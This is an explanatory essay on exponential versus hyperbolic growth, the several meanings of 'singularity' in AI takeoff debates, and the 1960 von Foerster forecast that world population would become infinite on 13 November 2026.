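# Exponential and hyperbolic growth, and whether a growth curve implies a horizon

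## Growth rates, doubling times and what "singularity" means

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, like savings at fixed interest. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Researchers have fitted these curves to world population, world economic output and progress in AI, and some have drawn large conclusions from the fit. In AI, the conclusions concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers often call this period "the singularity", but the word has several meanings, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from switching between them.

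### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches 102 after one year, about 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Its doubling time stays at 35 years as long as the growth rate holds, but the absolute increase per doubling rises, from 100 in the first to 400 in the third.

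Growth is exponential if its doubling time is constant. A quantity that grows by 0.01% a year is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of about 7,000 years, even though "exponential" has come to mean "very fast" in everyday speech.

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth appears as a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic vertical scale it appears as a straight line, because the scale gives equal space to equal multiples. The values 100, 200, 400 and 800 are evenly spaced, so a quantity with a fixed doubling time rises the same distance in every period. A line that bends upward on this scale means the growth rate is rising, and a line that flattens means it is falling.

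Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, made this check on gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year. The series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars, which is between fifteen and sixteen doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the last one took 19. On a logarithmic scale, even the best straight line fits the points badly.

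### One equation for several curves

A single equation covers exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and several slower kinds:

dY/dt = cY^(1+b)

Here Y is the quantity, dY/dt is how much it increases per unit of time, and c is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate, (dY/dt)/Y, equals cY^b. The feedback exponent b measures how strongly the growth rate rises with Y. The constant c affects only the speed of growth, so doubling it makes everything happen in half the time without changing the shape of the curve.

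When b is zero, Y^b is 1, so the growth rate is c and growth is exponential. When b is positive, each doubling of Y raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^b, so the next doubling takes 1/2^b as long. When b is negative, the growth rate falls as Y rises. Y still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At b = −1, Y grows by the same amount every year, which gives a straight line on an ordinary graph.

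The table follows a quantity that starts at 100 and needs 35 years for its first doubling, under four values of b.

| b | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (straight line) | 35 years | 70 years | 140 years | 245 years |
| 0 (exponential) | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | 105 years |
| 0.5 (hyperbolic) | 35 years | 24.7 years | 17.5 years | 77.2 years |
| 1 (hyperbolic) | 35 years | 17.5 years | 8.8 years | 61.3 years |

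In the last row, each doubling time is half the one before, so even infinitely many of them add up to only 70 years. The quantity therefore doubles infinitely many times within 70 years, which is why the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens for any positive b, but with the same first doubling time, a smaller b puts the date later. For b = 0.01, it is about 5,000 years away.

Different fields write this equation with different symbols. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied it to world population in *Doomsday*. Roodman (2020) applies it to gross world product in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical companion to the essay on the human trajectory. He credits von Foerster and his coauthors with first noticing how well it fits the very long run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for AI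 systems that help build better AI systems.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) both start from an idea production function, an equation from economics that gives the pace of technical progress from research effort and the existing level of technology. λ (lambda) stands for the returns to research effort and β (beta) for how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more AI researchers, the function reduces to the same growth equation, with b = λ − β.

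| Source | What grows | b in the source's letters | Value of b | Each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 1/k | 1.01 | 50% as long |
| Roodman | Gross world product | B | 0.55 | 68% as long |
| Ord | AI capability | r − 1 | left open | depends on r |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* | Quality of AI software | λ − β | 0.39 | 76% as long |

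The first two values are fits to historical data. The last is for full automation of AI research, which has not yet happened, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* offers it only as an illustration.

The letter r has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + b, while the two papers that work with λ and β use it for the returns ratio, λ divided by β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether growth is hyperbolic, but they differ as measures of how sharply it accelerates. The papers' own figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give an exponent of 1.39 and a ratio of 1.386, which are nearly equal only because β happens to be close to 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent would be 1.5 and the ratio 2.

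### The logistic curve

Fruit flies in a milk bottle do not follow the growth equation for long. They multiply almost exponentially while food and space are plentiful, then more slowly, and settle at a number the bottle can support. The S-shaped path they trace is a logistic curve, and its equation is

dY/dt = gY(1 − Y/K)

where K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate when Y is still tiny. The growth rate falls steadily from g to zero as Y approaches K. If g is 2% a year and K is 1,000, the growth rate is 1.8% when Y is 100, 1% when Y is 500 and 0.2% when Y is 900. The yearly increase is largest halfway up, at the inflection point. Von Foerster and colleagues mention the flies, and bacterial colonies in petri dishes, as populations that the curve fits reasonably well.

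Early on, forecasters can't tell the curve from an exponential. When Y is a hundredth of K, the growth rate is still 99% of g, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. Ord describes the true equation as containing an extra term, for an effect like overcrowding, that starts out very small and eventually dominates. Hyperbolic growth can also run into a ceiling. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that such limits would typically lower growth rates in finite systems long before anything became infinite.

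### Four meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula breaks down, as 1/x does when x is zero. Von Foerster and colleagues used the word in this sense in 1960 for the date, around 2027, at which their population formula becomes infinite. This kind of singularity is also called a finite-time singularity or blow-up, and its date is usually written t*. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models of AI expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some point before t*.

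The second meaning comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". A singularity in this sense is a horizon, a date beyond which a forecaster can say nothing.

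In a third sense, the singularity is a feedback loop of machine intelligence. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine.

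Finally, "singularity" can refer to accelerating change in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described a singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. He was explicit that growth rates stay finite. On his account, the change only looks like a break to people with present-day minds.

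The different meanings of "singularity" were mixed together from early on. Vinge quotes a recollection, published in 1958, of the mathematician John von Neumann talking about ever faster technical progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This use of the mathematical term combines acceleration with something like a horizon but, as Vinge points out, does not seem to involve superhuman minds.

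*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature. One of them puts the singularity at the inflection point of a logistic curve, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Sandberg also notes that the shared word leads some critics to assume, wrongly, that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. In his reading, few if any proponents think infinite progress is plausible. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer, from a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, that the world will become unknowable on that date.

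Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who belongs to one of the schools he describes, gives good reasons in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) for keeping the senses of "singularity" separate. He sets out a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as the recent past will expect too little. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can date future inventions with fair precision.
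- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do takes an equal intelligence.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, Yudkowsky). The core claim is that intelligence able to improve intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

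The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another, so anyone who holds all three strong claims has made a mistake. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, since much faster minds would by then be doing the engineering.

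None of the three schools requires a quantity to become infinite, and a quantity can become infinite in a model unrelated to them. The 1960 population formula, for example, does so but contains no machines. A feedback loop also need not make anything infinite in a finite time. If each round of improvements yields a tenth more than the round before, and every round takes a year, the result is ordinary exponential growth at 10% a year.

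Machine intelligence could overtake human intelligence without accelerating. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time. According to the paper, linear or slower growth could be enough for the weak kind. In Kurzweil's view, acceleration does not imply a horizon either, because people today can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

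A blow-up is a property of an equation, and the sign of b determines whether the growth equation has one. The other senses of "singularity" are claims about forecasters, machines and history. Which of these claims, if any, follow from the shape of a curve?

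## Exponential growth has no special point

Every stretch of an exponential curve has the same shape as every other, so very little follows from its shape. The point on a graph where slow growth often seems to turn into fast growth depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

### Moving along the curve is the same as rescaling it

A quantity that starts at Y₀ and grows exponentially follows the formula

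Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt)

where g is the growth rate, compounded continuously. After a further s years the quantity is

Y(t + s) = Y₀e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) × Y(t)

The factor e^(gs) does not contain t, so moving s years along the curve multiplies the height by the same number wherever one starts. For example, the quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every 35 years passes through 100, 200, 400 and 800 in its first 105 years. Between years 350 and 455, it passes through 102,400, 204,800, 409,600 and 819,200. Dividing these later figures by 1,024 gives the earlier ones, so nobody could tell graphs of the two periods apart without numbers on the axes.

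Exponentials are the only growth curves with no special point. If a short step along a curve multiplies its height by the same factor wherever the step starts, the curve grows at a constant proportional rate, which is the definition of exponential growth. A logistic curve has a special point where it inflects, and each step along a hyperbola brings it closer to the date at which it becomes infinite.

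### The "knee" moves with the axis

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the "knee of the curve" as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it becomes explosive. Kurzweil marks the knee on a graph with a vertical axis from 0 to 160. He thought in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach it.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the knee is the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height.

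| Top of the vertical axis | A tenth of the height | Year of the "knee" |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 7.3 |
| 16,000 | 1,600 | 10.6 |
| 160,000 | 16,000 | 14.0 |

The quantity is the same in every row, but making the axis ten times taller moves the knee 3.3 years later. Placing the knee at a fifth of the axis height instead of a tenth would move every knee in the table one year later, but a tenfold taller axis would still add 3.3 years. A geometric definition has the same problem. An exponential bends most sharply where the drawn line climbs at about 35 degrees, and where it reaches that angle depends on the scale of the axes. On a logarithmic scale, there is no bend. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012) makes the same objection to Kurzweil's knee in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

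The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a similar problem in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. On an ordinary graph, the nearly vertical part of an exponential is at the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. Kelly reproduces charts by Philip Winston that extend the same curve by ten years at a time. In each new chart, the point that used to look vertical is in the flat part.

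Kelly's other argument is weaker. It rests on a chart of major events in the history of life and technology, with logarithmic scales on both axes and time counted backwards from the present. The logarithmic time axis puts the present infinitely far to the right, so the line heads towards "now" no matter when the chart is drawn. But a straight line on that chart does not represent exponential growth, which would be straight only if the time axis were linear.

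Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, rejects the extension of that chart but concedes the main point, that an exponential looks mathematically the same everywhere. He defends the special moment by its consequences instead. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, along an identical stretch of the curve, and the consequences were far greater.

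This is a good defence of the idea that steady growth can have sudden effects, but it implies that the knee is not a feature of the curve. Eighty million nodes mattered more than eighty thousand because of facts about the world, such as how many people there are to connect. Modis also looks outside the curve when he tries to give the knee a meaning. For US oil production he uses the history of transport and suggests the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport.

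The second half of the chessboard is not a special point in exponential growth either. In the old story, an inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second and so on, and the emperor's trouble starts in the second half of the board. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing had reached about the halfway point, after slightly more than 32 doublings. The thirty-second doubling is special only because a chessboard has 64 squares.

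### Vertical ahead, flat behind

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that exponential technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although the curve is smooth throughout.

Over a long enough span, he is right. If a quantity has doubled five times and will double five times more, the coming rise is 32 times as large as the past one. On a graph that covers both, today's level is only 3% of the way up, so the past looks like a flat strip along the bottom. The same would have been true at any earlier date, so "always" is correct.

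Over a short span, an exponential curve looks almost like a straight line. For an economy that doubles every 35 years, the increase over the next three and a half years is only about 7% larger than the increase over the last three and a half. Kurzweil himself notes how straight the curve looks over short periods, and he thinks this is why forecasters so often assume the current pace will continue.

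Altman's essay opens with a much stronger claim: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An exponential looks the same from every point, so its shape can't show that we have passed a horizon or that a takeoff has started. Altman offers other evidence, including AI systems that are smarter than people in many ways and scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive. He also describes AI speeding up AI research, perhaps enough to do a decade's work in a year. If that happened, the growth rate would rise and the curve would no longer be an exponential.

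### Does each doubling add as much as all earlier growth?

Another common argument for a special moment uses the size of each doubling. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that exponential growth starts slowly but becomes explosive "because each doubling brings as much growth as the entire previous history combined".

A quantity that doubles from 100 to 200 does gain about as much as it gained in growing from almost nothing to 100. But this is true of every doubling, including the early ones that nobody noticed, so it can't explain why growth "becomes" explosive at some later point. It is also true of linear growth, in which a quantity rises from zero by the same amount each year. Exponential growth differs only in that each doubling takes the same time.

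O'Neill and colleagues introduce the argument with a remark by the physicist Albert Bartlett, whose own version concerns running totals. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, Bartlett (1978) points out that if consumption grows by 7% a year, the amount used in one decade roughly equals everything used before it. He illustrates this with wheat on a chessboard, where the fourth square takes 8 grains and the first three hold 7, while the sixth takes 32 and the first five hold 31. The result is true of every decade under exponential growth, but it does depend on the curve. If yearly consumption rose from zero in a straight line, the period in which it doubled would use three times as much as all previous years.

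### Where special dates come from

To get a date out of an exponential, one has to add a threshold: a number that comes from somewhere else, such as the size of a resource or the level of human performance. Let K now stand for that threshold. The quantity reaches it when

K = Y₀e^(gt)

Dividing by Y₀ and taking logarithms gives the crossing date, counted from today:

t = ln(K/Y₀)/g

If the true threshold is ten times higher than K, the date becomes ln(10K/Y₀)/g. The delay is ln(10)/g, or about 3.3 doubling times, however far away the threshold is. That is about 3.3 years for a quantity that doubles every year and 116 years for one that doubles every 35 years, so a forecaster can ignore the error in K only when growth is fast.

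Bartlett gives the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is 3% full. If the bacteria find three more bottles, which quadruples their space, they gain two minutes. Noon is special because of the bottle's size. Kurzweil's parable of a lake is similar. Lily pads cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. A bigger lake would have taken longer to cover.

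For a resource that people use up, the threshold applies to total consumption. If R is the amount left and r₀ is current yearly use, total use over the next T years is (r₀/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Setting this equal to R gives Bartlett's formula for the time until the resource runs out:

T = (1/g) × ln(gR/r₀ + 1)

Between 1890 and 1970, world oil production grew by about 7.04% a year. Bartlett calculates that if that growth continued, an Earth made entirely of oil would last 342 years, compared with about 410 billion years if consumption stayed at its 1970 level. He concludes that under exponential growth, one can reliably predict when a resource will run out without an accurate estimate of its size.

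That conclusion depends heavily on the growth continuing, as Bartlett's own figures for American coal show. Production grew by 6.69% a year from 1860 to 1910. At that rate, the low estimate of reserves would have run out around 1967, and the high estimate, nearly four times as large, would have lasted only until about 1990. But production levelled off after 1910 and stayed roughly flat for some sixty years, because oil and gas met the growing demand for energy. Both dates were far too early because the growth stopped, and the uncertainty about reserves contributed almost nothing to the error.

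The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to reach a threshold is the logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and its present level, divided by the growth rate. If the quantity doubles every year and the threshold is a thousand times its present level, the wait is about ten years. Raising the threshold tenfold extends the wait to 13.3 years. With the original threshold and a doubling time of two years, the wait is 20 years. If growth stops early, the quantity never reaches the threshold.

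Human intelligence is the threshold that matters most in arguments about AI. Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's functions run from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, as he believed it was doing, it crosses that hundredfold range in less than seven years. Kurzweil noted that this covers only the hardware. The software is harder to date this way because nobody has a comparable number for how much of it is needed or how much exists.

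Growth can look sudden when it crosses a threshold, even if it isn't accelerating. In a model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays fixed. People notice differences in intelligence much more easily near the human level than far below it, so machines would seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly overtake them. An impression of sudden progress is therefore poor evidence about the shape of the curve.

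### High growth rates and rising growth rates

Altman also writes that technological progress "will keep accelerating", which can mean that the yearly gain is rising or that the growth rate is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) distinguishes these as absolute and relative growth, and warns that the strength of any claim about acceleration depends on which one it refers to. An exponential accelerates only in the absolute sense.

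Thorstad adds that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, while with a doubling every two years it takes 20. But both cases are exponential and differ only in their growth rate. With a doubling every month, the same increase would take ten months. In summarizing the hypothesis, Thorstad writes of "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth", which covers both a high constant rate and one that keeps rising.

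Growth can speed up once and still be exponential afterwards. Suppose that a new technology raises an economy's growth rate from 2% to 20% a year, where it stays. The economy now doubles about every four years instead of every 35. On a logarithmic scale, the graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, and neither line reaches infinity at a finite date. The corner is a special date because that is when the technology raised the growth rate. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues report that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. That is growth of more than 200% a year, but the rate isn't rising, because the doubling time is constant.

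A growth rate can be very low even while it is rising. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, compares an exponential that grows by 0.24% a year with a hyperbola. In the year 1000, the hyperbola grows by only 0.09% a year. Its growth rate reaches 1.3% by 2000 and becomes infinite in about 2078.

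## Hyperbolic growth and the population forecast for 13 November 2026

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and the time left until then can be calculated from the quantity's growth rate and feedback exponent. In 1960, Von Foerster and colleagues calculated the date for world population as Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed. A month before it, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion.

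### How far away the blow-up is

The growth equation, dY/dt = cY^(1+b), is easiest to solve by following Y^(−b) instead of Y. When b is positive, Y^(−b) shrinks as Y grows, and it reaches zero when Y becomes infinite. Its rate of change is

d(Y^(−b))/dt = −bY^(−b−1) × cY^(1+b) = −bc

The powers of Y cancel, so Y^(−b) falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls this steadily reaches zero on a definite date. Starting from Y₀^(−b), it takes Y₀^(−b)/(bc) years. Today's growth rate is cY₀^b, so this is the same as

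time to blow-up = 1/(b × current growth rate)

The same straight line gives the doubling times. When Y doubles, Y^(−b) and the time left both fall to 2^(−b) times their earlier values, so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

Suppose a quantity is growing at 2% a year and b is 1. The blow-up is 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years away. The first doubling takes half that time, 25 years, and raises the growth rate to 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size and the blow-up is 18 days away.

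The table shows how the wait depends on b when the growth rate today is 2%.

| b | Time to blow-up | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 years | 18.8 years | 4.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 29.3 years | 20.7 years | 14.6 years |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 33.5 years | 31.2 years | 29.1 years |

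An exponential that grows at 2% doubles every 34.7 years, so the first doubling in the bottom row looks almost exponential.

### The same shape at every scale

Let T be the time left until the blow-up date t*. In terms of T, the solution of the growth equation is

Y = A/T^(1/b)

where A is a constant. If b is 1, halving the time left doubles Y, and it makes no difference whether T falls from 100 years to 50 or from 10 years to 5. Take the graph of the earlier fifty years, squeeze it tenfold towards t* and stretch it tenfold upwards, and it becomes the graph of the later five. A curve with this property is self-similar.

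An exponential looks the same after a shift along the time axis, while a hyperbola looks the same after a zoom, but only one centred on t*. This makes t* special, but the apparent "knee" of a hyperbola is as arbitrary as that of an exponential.

A hyperbola's growth rate also shows how much time, T, is left before the curve becomes infinite, because the rate equals 1/(bT). With b = 1, growth is 1% a year when 100 years are left, 2% at 50 years and 10% at 10 years.

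### The coalition argument

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that humans were an exception, and they used game theory to explain why. Creatures that communicate poorly compete with one another, each gaining at another's expense, but those that communicate well can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may be better at warding off dangers and improving living conditions, in which case its growth rate would rise with its size.

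They saw signs of such a coalition in the growth of cities and mass communication. The economist Michael Kremer later built a related idea, that more people produce more inventions, into a model of long-run growth. Hart (2026) says more simply in *News just in* that bacteria in ideal conditions multiply exponentially, but people have the advantage of being able to think.

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, which gives the growth equation with b = 1/k. Their argument gives a reason for b to be positive, but not for it to stay the same for two thousand years. Its constancy was a hypothesis to test against the data.

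### The fit and the date

They searched the literature for estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, dropped those that seemed to copy one another and kept 24. They then used least squares, a method that finds the curve with the smallest total squared error. It gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a blow-up date of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The resulting formula is

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

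where t is the year. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%. Since b is 1/0.990, or 1.01, each doubling takes almost exactly half of the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own equations give 0.50.) In 1960 the formula's doubling time was about 34 years. By the start of 2016 it was five and a half years, and by the end of 2025 about five months.

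Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption of communication loses some of its meaning that far back, and so accepted that the equation holds only when its mechanism operates.

The choice of day was a joke. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error is eleven years wide. According to a 1960 New York Times report, cited in a *Science* news story that Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) excerpts, von Foerster looked near the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, made the same point in an interview with Gibbs (2026)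 for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

Even the eleven-year range was too narrow, because it reflects the scatter of the estimates around the curve but assumes the equation will keep holding. Other curves also come close to the data. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive explainer of the model, notes that a blow-up around 2100 with k = 1.17 fits reasonably well by eye, and the physicists Johansen and Sornette later tried dates from 2030 to 2050.

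Von Foerster and colleagues supported the date by claiming that earlier rulers could have predicted it from the evidence of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. Each forecaster was also closer to the date than the one before, so the shrinking errors may not mean that the date was becoming more certain.

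| Forecaster | Approximate year | Time left | Error | Error as a share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 years | 300 years | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 years | 110 years | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 years | 30 years | 14% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 67 years | 10 years | 15% |

The time left is 1/(b × growth rate), so in any century, misjudging the growth rate by a given percentage puts the forecast date off by a similar percentage of the time left. Napoleon's error is a tenth of Charlemagne's mainly because he lived much nearer to 2026.

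### The demographers' objections

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the forecast in 1961, according to a list kept by Umpleby, a systems theorist who followed the debate for decades. At least one letter was a joke. Drawing on von Foerster's papers, MacEachern (2026) describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* how von Foerster mistook the joke for criticism, wrote a withering reply and had to revise it at the last moment.

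Demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true, but it does little to weaken the forecast, because the formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, when the formula predicts a population of 120 billion.

The birth rate sets a tighter limit, because the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Around 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population could not have grown by more than 3.5% a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate passes 3.5% in 1998. Better medicine, food and organization can speed up growth by preventing deaths, but only until there are none left to prevent. After that, the birth rate would have had to keep rising for the population to stay on the curve.

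In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted on Slashdot. Von Foerster and colleagues answered their critics that year in *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demography, a projection gives the consequences of stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

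### Thirty years ahead of schedule

Dorn was wrong about the record. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, rounded.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
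| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The world's population was above the formula's prediction in 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin published a note in *Science* called *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and still above it in 1987, when Umpleby published his note *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population ahead of schedule even in the early 1990s, halfway between the forecast and its date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates the failure to the 1990s.

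World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula gave about 1.6%. By the mid-1970s the actual rate had fallen below the formula's, and the gap kept widening. Because of the extra growth in the 1960s, the actual population stayed above the formula's figure until about 1993. In that year the formula's population figure was almost exactly right, but its growth rate was nearly twice the real one. Comparing growth rates could have revealed the formula's failure more than a decade before it appeared in the totals.

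The formula's accuracy up to the 1990s is therefore weak evidence for hyperbolic growth after 1960. An exponential that starts from 3 billion people in 1960 and grows at 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, gives 4.0 billion in 1975, 6.6 billion in 2000 and 9.8 billion in 2020. All three figures are closer to the actual population than the hyperbola's, although by 2020 the exponential is also far too high.

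### Why growth slowed

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In the 1960s women had about five children each on average. They now have a little over two, close to the level at which a population stops growing in the long run.

Demographers call the larger pattern the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, while birth rates stay high. The gap widens, so population growth accelerates. Later, birth rates also fall and the gap closes. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote when the gap was near its widest, and in their equation it keeps widening without limit.

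Their coalition argument may still have been right about mortality, since cooperation on a larger scale did help people live longer. But they treated births and deaths as a single quantity, and modern societies lowered both. City life, one of the paper's signs of coalition, usually goes with smaller families.

After the mid-1970s, the feedback exponent b was no longer close to 1. Population rose by about 84 million a year between 1975 and 2000 and by about 85 million a year between 2000 and 2020. This growth was very nearly linear, which corresponds to b = −1. Over those 45 years, the percentage growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to population, the opposite of what the coalition argument predicts.

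Cohen's criticism applies more to the equation than to the paper. The last part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to control births. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to just over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the proposals they mentioned included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Families have since shrunk to about that size. Some governments used force, as China did under its one-child policy, but most countries had no such central control.

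MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had expected something like this. She wrote in November 1960, after reading about the forecast in Time magazine, that overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women were allowed to have only the children they wanted. She was pregnant again in middle age and had two teenage daughters, and she described other women whom doctors and the law had left without a choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with her.

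### One hyperbola or several curves?

The failure after 1960 leaves open whether population had followed a hyperbola until then. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko examines this question using newer estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds several stages.

- **10,000 to 3000 BCE.** Growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
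- **3000 BCE to about 1700.** Growth accelerated slowly, along a curve that becomes infinite in the year 3130.
- **About 1700 to 2000.** The yearly increase jumped about fourfold, and population moved onto a much steeper curve that becomes infinite in 2030.
- **After 2000.** Population fell below that curve.

For the two middle stages, he uses an equation in which the growth rate is the sum of a constant and a term proportional to population. The constant dominates while the population is small, so growth is almost exponential. As the population increases, the other term becomes dominant and growth approaches a hyperbola with b = 1. Although the equation can describe both kinds of growth, he needed different constants before and after 1700.

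To check for a hyperbola, Yakovenko plots 1/N against time. If the growth is hyperbolic with b = 1, then 1/N, which is Y^(−b), falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. This is good support for part of the 1960 result, since better data gave almost the same exponent and date.

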